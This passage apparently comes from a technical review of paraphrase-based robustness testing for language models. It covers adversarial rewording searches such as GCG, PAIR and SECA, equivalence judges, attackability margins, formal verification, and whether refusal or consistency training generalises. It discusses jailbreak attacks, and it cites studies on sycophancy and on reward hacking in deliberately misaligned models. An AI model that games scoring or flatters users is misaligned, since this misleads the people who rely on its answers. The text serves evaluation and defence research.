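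The second judge has to stay outside the search. If the search can keep trying until both judges accept a candidate, enough attempts can still get an altered candidate past them. With independent error rates of 2% and 10%, both judges wrongly accept 0.2% of altered candidates, and over 270 such candidates the false success rate is 42%. Using the second judge only once, at the end, would keep that rate at about 10%.

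Sharma and colleagues' threshold experiment with GCG gives an idea of how many apparent successes a final judge can remove. Even at the strictest cosine threshold, the two-way entailment test rejected 80% of them on Llama 3.2 1B and three-quarters on Gemma 3 1B. For PAIR and SECA, a language model also checked equivalence during the search, so the final test was less independent.

People can often review every successful rewording, because there are far fewer successes than candidates. A success rate of 36.9% on 218 questions gives about 80 rewordings. At the earlier price of $0.65 for five ratings per rewording, reviewing them would cost about $52. The reviewers should not see the target model's responses, since knowing that a rewording caused a failure may influence their verdict. Mixing in some rewordings that did not cause failures helps hide which ones did.

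The tester can add **known non-equivalent controls**, which are questions altered so that their meaning changes, such as 24 = 3p, to the candidates and count how many the judge admits. To estimate false successes per question, the tester gives each question about as many controls as the search produces altered candidates, then counts the questions for which the judge admits at least one control. Morris's antonym attack is a tougher control because it searches for altered text that the judge will accept. Neither control covers every change that a language model might make by accident, so the result depends on how well the controls imitate real mistakes.

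The interval for a success rate usually reflects only the number of questions, but it should also include the judge's error. For SECA on Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported standard error is 3.0 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 31% to 43%. This interval leaves out the uncertainty in the judge's precision of 0.774. If that precision comes from 31 accepted pairs, its standard error is √(0.774 × 0.226 / 31) ≈ 0.075.

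For a product of two independent estimates, the relative errors combine approximately as

(SE of A × P) / (A × P) = √[(SE of A / A)² + (SE of P / P)²],

where SE is the standard error, A is the reported success rate and P is the precision. With annotator A's verdicts, the corrected rate is 29% with an interval of about 21% to 36%. With annotator B's, it is 25% with an interval of about 18% to 32%. The tester should report both, because the formula doesn't include the disagreement between annotators. It also can't allow for an audit of the wrong kind of pairs. Reading every success would remove the uncertainty about precision, apart from the annotators' own mistakes and disagreements.

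A break-even calculation is useful when the right precision is unknown. The original questions broke Qwen-2.5-7B 10.2% of the time, and SECA's rewordings had a measured success rate of 36.9%. Suppose every false equivalence counts as a failed attack. Since 10.2/36.9 ≈ 0.28, the rewordings still broke the model more often than the original questions as long as at least 28% of their successes were faithful. Both annotators' figures are well above 28%.

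## Interpreting a found edge and a failed search

A confirmed edge shows that at least one faithful rewording makes the model fail. How close that rewording is to the original is harder to interpret. Suppose a search finds a failure with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for one question and 0.90 for another. A better search might find a closer failure on the second question, so the higher score on the first doesn't necessarily mean the model is more fragile there. The score also measures distance in the judge's embedding. Because the target model represents text differently, the same distance can be a large change for the target on one question and a small change on another.

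### How far the target can move within the judge's budget

In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) work out the largest change in the target's representation that a similarity threshold allows. They scale the judge's embeddings to length 1, so the distance d between two embeddings and their cosine similarity S are related by d² = 2 − 2S. A similarity threshold τ therefore gives a distance budget η = √(2(1 − τ)), which is 0.1 when τ = 0.995.

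Their analysis needs changes that can be as small as we like, which real words don't allow. One way to make such changes is to blend words, so that a position in the algebra question holds 99% "value" and 1% "amount". Let u be a list of numbers that describes how far the text has moved in several such directions, with u = 0 for the original. The *Jacobian* of the target's embedding, J_M, is the matrix of rates at which each entry of the embedding changes with each entry of u. For small u, the target's embedding moves by about J_M u, so the squared distance it moves is about uᵀAu, where A = J_MᵀJ_M and ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. The judge's embedding moves by a squared distance of about uᵀBu, where B is computed in the same way from the judge's Jacobian.

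The problem is then to maximise uᵀAu, subject to uᵀBu ≤ η².

The best u must use the whole budget, because otherwise scaling it up would move the target further. At the maximum, the two expressions must also increase fastest in the same direction, or a small sideways step would move the target further at no extra cost. This gives the condition

Au = λBu.

A number λ that satisfies this for some nonzero u is a *generalised eigenvalue* of A and B. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀAu = λuᵀBu = λη². The largest possible movement of the target is therefore η√λ*, where λ* is the largest generalised eigenvalue.

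Suppose there are two directions, with diagonal matrices A = diag(9, 1) and B = diag(1, 4). With a budget of 0.1, we maximise 9u₁² + u₂² subject to u₁² + 4u₂² ≤ 0.01. The generalised eigenvalues are 9/1 = 9 and 1/4.

| | Distance moved by the judge | Distance moved by the target |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget on the first direction (u₁ = 0.1, u₂ = 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Whole budget on the second direction (u₁ = 0, u₂ = 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.05 |

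The largest movement is 0.1 × √9 = 0.3. At another input with the same B but A = diag(1, 1), the largest movement would be only 0.1. Both inputs have the same similarity threshold, but the first allows three times as much internal change.

A large λ* can mean that the target overreacts to a harmless change (brittleness) or that the judge underreacts to an important one (false equivalence), and neither λ* nor the threshold can distinguish the two. If the first direction leads from 24 = 2p towards 24 = 3p, the target should respond strongly, and the error is in the judge. If the judge doesn't respond to some direction at all, λ* has no upper limit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari avoid this in their experiments by adding a small number to the diagonal of B.

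### From internal movement to a changed answer

The target's representation can move a long way without changing its answer. In a classifier with two classes and a linear final step, the score is w·e + b, where e is the text's embedding, w is a fixed direction of length 1 and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the class. The margin γ is the score's distance from zero, and only movement along w can reduce it. Within the budget, the score can change by at most η√Σ, where

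Σ = wᵀJ_M B⁻¹J_Mᵀw.

The smallest budget that can change the class is therefore Z = γ/√Σ, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the attackability-adjusted margin. In the example, let J_M = diag(3, 1) and γ = 0.12. If w points along the first direction, Σ = 9 and Z = 0.04, so a budget of 0.1 is enough to change the class. If w points along the second, Σ = 1/4 and Z = 0.24, so that budget is too small. λ* is 9 in both cases.

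They tested this on FinBERT, a model that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, with the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the judge. The sentences came from the part of the Financial PhraseBank on which all annotators had agreed. FinBERT labelled 190 of 200 sampled sentences correctly. For 185 of these, they calculated Z from generated paraphrases, usually about 35 per sentence.

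Z ranked the sentences fairly well. Given one sentence with a label-changing paraphrase within a typical budget and one without, Z would rank the first as more vulnerable 91% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.91). The rank correlation between Z and the distance to the nearest label-changing paraphrase was 0.58. These results are for Z, not λ*. With the paraphrases, λ* was typically about 30 times as large as Σ, so most of the movement λ* measures had little effect on the label.

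The AUC is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the same paraphrases to calculate Z and to check whether the label changed. A tester who calculates Z this way has already run all the paraphrases through the target and knows which ones change the label. The paper also doesn't compare Z with the margin γ alone, which might have ranked the sentences nearly as well.

Z is also a poor guide to how far away the edge is. For every sentence, the nearest label-changing paraphrase was further away than Z predicted. The theory assumes that embeddings change in proportion to u, and in a test with blended words this was true for budgets up to about 0.03. But every generated paraphrase was at least about 0.25 from its original, so real rewordings may lie well outside the range where the approximation works. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari acknowledge that the theory is local and doesn't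 include a method for estimating the matrices from real paraphrases. They recommend using Z to rank inputs, which would let a tester focus the search on the sentences that seem most vulnerable.

### What a failed search rules out

If a search finds no failure, the tester knows only that none of the candidates the search tried caused one. In the earlier comparison on Llama-3-3B, for example, a tester who used only GCG would have missed most of the failures that SECA found.

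A search's success depends on the number of candidates as well as the method. In the FinBERT experiment, searches limited to four paraphrases per sentence changed the label for at most 11% of sentences. This rose to 31% with 25 paraphrases and 39% with all of them. The linear theory predicted 97%, but part of that gap comes from the theory's tendency to overestimate vulnerability. The 39% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's correlation of 0.58, which is given for 184 sentences that supposedly had at least one label-changing paraphrase, because 184 is nearly all the sentences in the experiment. The search may have missed changes outside its range of budgets, or changes to a label other than the nearest competitor.

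A failed search is stronger evidence if the tester ran it on a random sample of questions. As with the earlier tests of judges, if none of 100 trials succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 3%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that this limit applies only to the same search on similar questions. A different search could still succeed on many of them.

Testing every member of a finite set gives even stronger evidence. If a tester allows four word choices in each of four positions, there are 4⁴ = 256 wordings, and a model that passes on all of them has no failures in that set. This requires no assumption about how the set was sampled, but if the model's outputs are random, the tester needs to sample several outputs for each wording.

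*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies exhaustive checking to an embedding model, which could serve as the judge. For each text, the tester lists some edits that preserve meaning and some that change it. The method takes the smallest squared distance from the original to any meaning-changing edit and subtracts the largest squared distance to any meaning-preserving edit. If the result is positive, some threshold separates the two lists for that text, though the result applies only to the listed edits. In the invented scores for the algebra question, the faithful rewording had a cosine of 0.86 and the meaning-changing edit, 24 = 3p, had 0.97. The squared distances are 0.28 and 0.06, so the result is 0.06 − 0.28 = −0.22 and no threshold works.

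### When the candidates cover the neighbourhood

A failed search can also rule out failures among inputs it never tried, if every such input is close enough to one that it did try. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make this precise for their linear model. Suppose that every point within η − δ of the original, measured in the judge's embedding, is within δ of some candidate. The search will then find a score change of at least

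(η − 2δ)√Σ,

compared with the true maximum of η√Σ. To see why, take the worst direction and go a distance η − δ along it, which changes the score by (η − δ)√Σ. Some candidate is within δ of that point. It is still inside the budget, and its score change can be smaller by at most δ√Σ.

For a budget of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a failed search therefore rules out failures up to a budget of 0.08. In the example with Σ = 9, the search would find a change of at least 0.24 out of a possible 0.3.

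The difficulty is the number of candidates. Covering a ball of radius 0.09 in q dimensions takes at least 9^q balls of radius 0.01, because each small ball has only 1/9^q of the larger ball's volume. That is 81 balls in two dimensions and about 3.5 billion in ten. The main FinBERT results with blended words used 32 dimensions.

A tester who knows the direction that changes the score most only needs to cover the line in that direction. But real paraphrases can leave large gaps along it. In the FinBERT experiment, the largest gap was typically as long as the whole budget for budgets up to about 0.35, and about 83% of the budget for larger ones. The paper also has a version of the coverage result for random candidates, but it requires them to be spread continuously through the space, which rules out ordinary sentences generated by a language model. For text, a tester will seldom be able to meet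 the coverage condition, which mostly serves to explain why a failed search is weak evidence.

### Proving that a region contains no failure

Formal verification proves a property of every point in a region instead of testing candidate inputs. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) applies it to small classifiers that recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a robot or ask for medical advice. One motivation is legal. If a law requires a chatbot to disclose when asked that it isn't human, the chatbot has to recognise the question in any wording.

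The classifier assigns each sentence's embedding to a class. The verifier receives the classifier and a region of the embedding space, and tries to prove that every point in the region gets the same class. It can do this by calculating bounds. Suppose that in one region, coordinate a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and coordinate c lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The classifier computes h = max(0, a − c) and then the score 2h − 0.1. Since a − c is between 0.1 and 0.5, the score is between 0.1 and 0.9. The score is positive throughout the region, so all of its infinitely many points get the same class, and the verifier doesn't have to test any of them.

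A proof can fail even when the claim is true, because the bounds it uses are too loose. For example, a − (a − 0.1) always equals 0.1, but if a can vary by 0.2, bounding the two terms separately gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3. Casadio and colleagues used ERAN, which computes tighter bounds than this but can still fail to prove a true claim, and Marabou, which can in principle settle every case. A failed proof also doesn't show that the model fails on any real wording, since the points it misclassifies may not correspond to any real text.

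They compared three kinds of region. The first two are cubes around each sentence's embedding, extending 0.005 or 0.05 in each direction. The third is a box just large enough to contain the embeddings of a sentence and several rewordings of it. An earlier version of the paper, *NLP Verification* (2024), gives these results for ERAN:

| Region | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: new rewordings inside a region | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: new rewordings inside a region |
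|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cubes | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Larger cubes | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

ERAN proved 97.9% of the small medical cubes, but they contained only 10 of 11,209 new rewordings. Reporting only the proof rate would make the classifier seem very robust, even though the proofs covered almost no wording that anyone might use. The larger regions contained many more rewordings, but the percentages in the table also count rewordings in regions that ERAN couldn't prove. For robot questions, 47.7% of rewordings fell inside some box, but ERAN proved only 1.8% of the boxes. Marabou proved 11.7% of the robot boxes and 61.6% of the medical boxes.

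Training the classifier on the worst points in each box helped. In a later experiment with better rewordings, Marabou proved 73% of the medical boxes, and the proved boxes contained 71% of the test rewordings. For robot questions, both figures were about 22%. Users' own wordings might fall outside the boxes more often than the test rewordings did. The medical test set had about 16 rewordings for each of the 989 original sentences, of the same kinds and in the same numbers as the rewordings that defined the boxes.

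A proved region can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If its embedding falls in the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will treat it as a question about being human. The researchers call this an *embedding error*. It was rare in their tests, affecting at most 3 of 3,400 regions for robot questions and none for medical ones, but they could count only the errors they found with their test sentences.

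The proof covers only the classifier, not the much larger embedding model. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best verifier could handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while BERT has about 110 million and current language models have billions. They therefore propose putting a small verified classifier in front of a language model to send sensitive questions to a system with fixed replies. Work on small text classifiers continues. Casadio and colleagues contributed the first language benchmark to an annual competition for verifiers in 2024, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes a language benchmark from that year.

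### The worst wording and the wordings people use

A search looks for the wording that fails most often, and that wording's failure rate is the *worst-case rate*. Users experience the *everyday rate*, which is the failing share defined earlier, with each wording weighted by how many users choose it.

Suppose a model always fails on wording A, which 1 user in 10,000 chooses, and fails 5% of the time on wording B, which half of users choose. It never fails on any other wording. The worst-case rate is 100%, and the everyday rate is 0.01% + 2.5% = 2.51%. A successful search would return wording A, but fixing the failure on A would lower the everyday rate only to 2.5%. Halving the failures on B would lower it to 1.26%.

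The everyday rate is better for deciding which model gives users fewer wrong answers, and it is easier to estimate. If a tester randomly samples 1,000 questions from users' records and the model gets 20 wrong, the estimated failure rate is 2%, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The tester marks each answer against the question the user asked, so the estimate doesn't need an equivalence judge and false equivalences can't inflate it. A worst-case result has no comparable margin of error and is a lower limit that depends on how long and how well someone searched.

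The worst case matters more if a single failure could do serious harm or if someone may look for failures deliberately. Wording A has made up 1 in 10,000 questions, so at a million questions a day it would cause about 100 failures, which may be acceptable for algebra but not for medical advice. A random sample of 1,000 questions would miss it about 90% of the time. Once people know that A causes failures, they can use it as often as they like, so its past share no longer predicts how often the model will fail.

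Many paraphrase tests measure neither quantity. Yu and colleagues note that such tests usually generate paraphrases using fixed strategies, similarity filters or a preference for variety, rather than looking for wordings that reveal weaknesses. The average result over these paraphrases can be useful for comparing models on the same wordings, but it isn't an everyday failure rate unless the paraphrases resemble what users write.

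A tester can connect the two measures by checking how common a discovered failure is. The narrowing procedure described earlier might show that the model fails on algebra questions that put "doubling the value of" before the unknown. The tester can then look for that pattern in users' questions and measure the failure rate on the matches. If 1 in 200 algebra questions has the pattern and the model gets 80% of those wrong, these failures add 0.4 percentage points to the everyday failure rate on algebra.

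## Testing whether training has widened a behaviour

Suppose developers find that a model fails on "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" and train it on that wording until it reliably answers 12. The model may now handle most wordings of the question, or it may have learned only this sentence. It may also now answer 12 too readily, even when asked to solve 24 = 3p. Developers can't distinguish these outcomes by retesting the wording they trained on, because the model passes in every case.

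### A before-and-after protocol

1. Confirm each failure on fresh samples.
2. Before training, divide the inputs into a repair set and a test set. The test set should contain new wordings of the repaired questions, other questions with the same pattern, and similar questions that need a different answer.
3. Using the untrained model's embeddings, record the distance from each test input to the nearest repair input.
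4. Run the untrained model on the whole test set.
5. Train on the repair set only, then run the trained model on the same test set with the same settings and scorer.
6. Compare the results before and after training at each distance, and separately for the questions that need a different answer.

The first step screens out chance failures, which would otherwise look like successful repairs when the model passed on a retest. *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (2026) selected a task for repair only if the model failed all nine attempts, three in each of three runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% would qualify only 0.2% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would qualify 39% of the time. This rule finds lasting failures but excludes nearly all the wordings that fail about half the time.

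The distances have to be measured in the model before training because training changes the embeddings. If training works by making the model represent different wordings similarly, distances measured afterwards will be smallest where training worked best.

Here is how the results might look, with invented numbers.

| Test inputs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings close to the repaired ones | 40% | 90% |
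| New wordings far from them | 60% | 65% |
| Similar questions with other answers, such as 24 = 3p | 95% | 70% |

Training improved results by 50 percentage points on nearby inputs and by 5 points on more distant ones. Without the untrained model's results for comparison, the tester would see only 90% and 65%, and would underestimate how local the repair was. The last row shows that the new behaviour has also spread to questions where it is wrong.

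A general benchmark can miss that kind of damage. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) tests repairs meant to make models refuse harmful requests. For each harmful request that a model wrongly answered, it includes 19 variants that the model should also refuse and 10 harmless neighbours that it should still answer. Five of the neighbours keep the structure of the original request and five reuse its key words. The two scores are the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless neighbours not refused.

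Some repairs that worked well on the harmful variants made models refuse many neighbouring harmless requests, while accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, hardly changed. Canesse and colleagues tested methods that adjust a model's internal activations as it runs, but the same scores would also work for further training. These scores measure only refusal, so a harmless request counts as preserved even if the answer has become worse.

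### How far refusal spread from 47 prompts

In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect of training varies with distance. They fine-tuned three open-weight models to refuse 47 harmful prompts, then tested them on 2,999 others. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each model saw 1,600 training examples, so each prompt came up about 34 times.

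They sampled 10 responses to every test prompt before training and 10 after. A language model, OLMo 3.1 32B, labelled each response as refusing, complying or ambiguous, and they dropped the ambiguous ones. They measured each test prompt's distance to the nearest of the 47 training prompts in the untrained model's embeddings, then rescaled the distances to run from 0 to 1. Using the target's embeddings avoids the mismatch between judge and target discussed earlier.

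Refusal fell with distance from the training prompts in all three models. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve that is flat near those prompts, falls in the middle and is flat again far away. The last two rows of the table give the levels of the two flat parts for the embedding that showed the strongest effect.

| Refusal rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before training | 29.9% | 12.1% | 28.5% |
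| Average after training | 80.8% | 85.6% | 73.6% |
| After training, near | 100% | 96% | 87% |
| After training, far | 22% | 57% | 26% |

The averages show that training on 47 prompts changed the models' responses to many others, so the models did not simply memorise the training prompts. But most of the test prompts were deliberately chosen to be close to the training prompts, and only 384 were a random sample of the rest. The averages would probably be lower on a more representative set.

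Llama and Qwen refused distant prompts slightly less often than their average before training, which suggests that the repair had little effect at that distance. This comparison is rough because refusal rates before training may also have varied with distance. Wang and colleagues plot those earlier rates beside the curves, but they fitted the curves to the refusal rate after training, not to the change in it. Mistral still refused 57% of distant prompts, far above its average of 12.1% before training, so the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning generalises "only" locally seems too strong for Mistral.

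The size of the drop also depends on how one measures distance. With an embedding taken from the prompt's last token, refusal fell from 89% to 49% for Llama, from 90% to 68% for Mistral and from 80% to 46% for Qwen. With an average over all tokens, the evidence that distance mattered was much weaker for Mistral. The embedding behind the table uses the main direction of the model's internal states, and according to the paper, its method for orienting such directions could get the sign wrong in another experiment. Such an error would make similar prompts look far apart, so the last-token results may be a safer guide to the size of the effect.

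How far a repair spread in a given model also depended on the number of training examples. Mistral's average refusal rate rose by about 2 points with 200 examples and 74 with 1,600. Qwen gained at most 2 points with up to 800 examples, but about 45 with 1,600.

Wang and colleagues found little general damage. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2 points on 200 questions, and no model refused more than 1 of 30 harmless prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate of unwanted refusals could be as high as about 15%. They don't report how close the harmless prompts were to the 47 training prompts, so this check could have missed the kind of damage that Canesse and colleagues looked for.

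The limits Wang and colleagues give include the small size of the models, the single judge and the use of the untrained models' embeddings. Each setting also had only one random seed, though a second set of runs with slightly more trainable weights gave similar results. The test prompts were other harmful requests, not rewordings of the 47. That is reasonable for refusal, since a model should refuse all of them, but it doesn't measure how well a repair spreads to other wordings of the same question.

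### Training as coverage

Wang and colleagues use a simple model of repeated testing and repair, in which training on an input fixes the behaviour within a distance ε of that input and nowhere else. An evaluator sends queries, and a trainer adds them to the training data along with altered copies. A query succeeds if it lies outside the area where training has fixed the behaviour so far.

In their smallest example, the inputs lie on a circle of circumference 1. The evaluator has five queries, at 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5, and sends them in order. The trainer can copy stored points by moving them a third or two thirds of the way round. With ε = 0.08, the game can go like this:

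| Round | Query | Already covered? | What the trainer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 2 | 1/5 | no | 1/5, and copies at 2/3 and 13/15 |
| 3 | 2/5 | no | 2/5 |
| 4 | 3/5 | yes | – |

The copies in round 2 cover the queries at 3/5 and 4/5, because each copy is 1/15 ≈ 0.067 away from one of those queries. The evaluator finds three failures instead of five. No copy can be closer than 1/15 to a query the trainer hasn't yet seen, so if ε is 1/15 or less, copying doesn't help and the trainer has to learn all five queries one at a time.

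In general, with p equally spaced queries and copies made by moving points in steps of 1/q, the critical range is

ε* = gcd(p, q) / (pq),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For p = 5 and q = 3 this gives 1/15. If the trainer could move points by fifths instead, copies of one query would land exactly on the other four, and even a tiny ε would be enough. The equivalent for text is that training on many rewordings may not help if they are of a different kind from the ones users write or testers try.

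The mathematical model leaves out a good deal. Its coverage stops abruptly at ε, whereas refusal in the experiment declined gradually, and it doesn't include the refusals that the language models already gave before training. In the mathematical model, training never undoes an earlier repair, and more coverage is always better, so it has no equivalent of a repair that does harm by spreading to 24 = 3p. The detailed results also apply only to a circle, whereas language-model embeddings have thousands of dimensions.

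A tester needs new inputs for each round because developers can train on a test set once they have seen it. After that, a better score doesn't show whether the repair has spread to other inputs. Keeping some of the test inputs private avoids this.

### Training against perturbations inside the model

Developers can also try to widen a behaviour by training on changed versions of each input. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, propose Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, which changes the model's internal state instead of the text. They had noticed that the paraphrase with the worst response tended to lie further from the original in the model's embedding space. The link was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.36 between this distance and the loss of quality.

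The method alternates between two steps. With the model's weights fixed, it looks for the largest change δ to the internal state at one layer that satisfies

|J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ κ,

where J is the model's loss on a good response to the input and κ is a small tolerance. The loss is low when the model finds that response likely. Then, with δ fixed, the method adjusts the weights to make the good response more likely. On some examples it uses ordinary fine-tuning instead.

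Only the limit on J keeps the meaning fixed, and it is a weak substitute for an equivalence judge. Also, δ may not correspond to any sentence. The limit excludes the most useful rewordings, because those that make the model fail badly usually make the good response much less likely, which raises J.

Fu and Barez tested the method on 100 user queries, each with 10 human-checked paraphrases. The score is a win rate, the estimated probability that GPT-4o mini prefers the model's response over GPT-4's response to the original query. Each cell gives the result for ordinary fine-tuning, then for the new method.

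| Win rate, % | Original wording | Average | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.06, 12.56 | 15.39, 15.48 | 1.44, 1.99 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.85, 11.05 | 12.62, 14.05 | 0.01, 1.59 |
| Llama 2 13B (40 queries) | 12.47, 13.31 | 13.24, 14.08 | 0.04, 4.01 |

The worst-wording score rose for all three models, but only by 0.55 to 3.97 points. With 40 queries, each query counts for 2.5 points, so even the largest gain could come from two queries. A second table in the paper gives the method's worst-wording score on Llama 3 8B as 4.98 instead of 1.99, a difference several times the gain over ordinary fine-tuning on that model. Llama 3 8B also did worse on the original wordings. These results are too uncertain to show that the method widens good behaviour.

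Repairing only part of a model has also had limited success. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), retraining three layers of Llama 3 fixed 11.3% of its failures under meaning-preserving changes. Adding correction vectors to a model's internal states fixed 5.2% to 12.2% of failures, depending on the model.

### Training for consistency

In Fu and Barez's tests on Llama 3 8B, a simpler method trained the model to respond to a paraphrase as it had responded to the original. This method did better on the worst wording, scoring 3.09, but the average score fell from 15.39 to 11.64. The responses may therefore have become more alike partly because the better ones got worse.

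This is a form of *consistency training*, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers to related inputs. It needs no correct answers, so the training data takes less work to prepare. *Position* (2026) argues for making self-consistency a training goal, including across paraphrases. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning towards a similar goal.

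*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether such training spreads to new wordings. Its method puts each question to the model in several wordings. If the model gives the same answer to more than half of them, that answer becomes the target. Otherwise, the method skips the question. It then trains the model towards the target on every wording, and pulls the model's less confident answers towards its more confident ones.

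They measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get the same answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, average agreement over 11 datasets rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, and F1, the average of precision and recall described earlier, rose by 8.9 points. Training on one dataset usually raised agreement on others too, in 64 of 80 combinations.

Hejabi and colleagues also trained a model on 5 or 10 wordings of the tasks in four datasets and tested it on 5 held-out wordings. Agreement and F1 generally improved over the untrained model, although one dataset did slightly worse with 10 training wordings than with 5. The wordings were ordinary templates, so the experiment doesn't test how the trained model would perform on wordings found by searching for ones it handles badly.

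Agreement can rise without any gain in correctness. Suppose a model answers the algebra question in nine wordings, giving the wrong answer, 10, for six of them and the right answer, 12, for three. Agreement is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2)/(9 × 8) = 50%. Training towards the majority answer could raise agreement to 100% and make the model wrong every time. Something similar happened on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Qwen's agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

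In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk by using only prompts on which the model already behaved well when training it to resist jailbreaks. They paired each clean prompt with a version containing something the model should ignore, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. One of their two methods trains the model to respond to both versions as it did to the clean one, and the other trains it to have similar internal activations on both.

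Both methods reduced *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Gemma 2 2B avoided it 49% of the time before training and 64% after the activation method. Training on responses protected Gemini 2.5 Flash better against harmful requests, but the model then answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% after the activation method. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training can also make a model consistently unsafe.

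Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested that possibility with seven methods on 108 models that they had deliberately given undesirable behaviours. Training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but usually made sycophancy worse. Sycophancy fell in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. This seems to conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results, though the difference may arise because Africa and Mani started with models already trained to confirm users' answers.

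Several of the methods generate a few responses and train on the one with the highest score, for example the one the model is most confident in. Suppose 30% of responses are sycophantic and these always score highest. The top-scoring response of three will then be sycophantic 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time. If they always score lowest, the figure is 0.3³ ≈ 3%. Africa and Mani prove a general version of this result, but they also found that training on the model's own responses without selection explained much of the improvement in other bad habits. A tester should therefore compare the repaired model with both the model before this training and one trained on unselected responses.

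### Alignment evaluations need larger baselines

The same protocol could test whether training has widened honesty or reduced sycophancy, but scores for such behaviours can be noisy even before training. In a five-day project in 2026, participants in a research training programme reworded prompts from evaluations of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. They tried 26 variations, from changes of format to changes of tone and framing, on 14 models.

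The results were inconsistent. More capable models were not clearly more stable, and deeper changes did not have clearly larger effects than superficial ones. However, presenting a request as hypothetical increased sycophancy, mostly in less capable models, though a few Llama models accounted for much of that pattern. In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed nearly all the models' scores more than repeating the original did. The evidence for this was weaker in the other two tests.

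The project had two or three original prompts per evaluation, with 20 responses to each original and 4 to each variation. For a yes-or-no behaviour that occurs half the time, the difference between the rates for an original and one of its variations has a standard error of √(0.25/20 + 0.25/4) ≈ 27 percentage points. On a single prompt, even a change of 50 points could be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% would require about 90 responses to each wording.

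Collecting more responses per prompt would not make up for having so few prompts. If the true effect of a rewording varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over three prompts has a standard error of at least about 9 points, however many responses the tester collects. With 50 prompts, this minimum falls to about 2. A larger study would also need to check the quality of the rewordings and of the judge, and to test combinations of changes, system prompts and longer conversations. Some variations, such as hypothetical framing, arguably change what the user is asking, so people should decide in advance which ones ought to leave the response unchanged.
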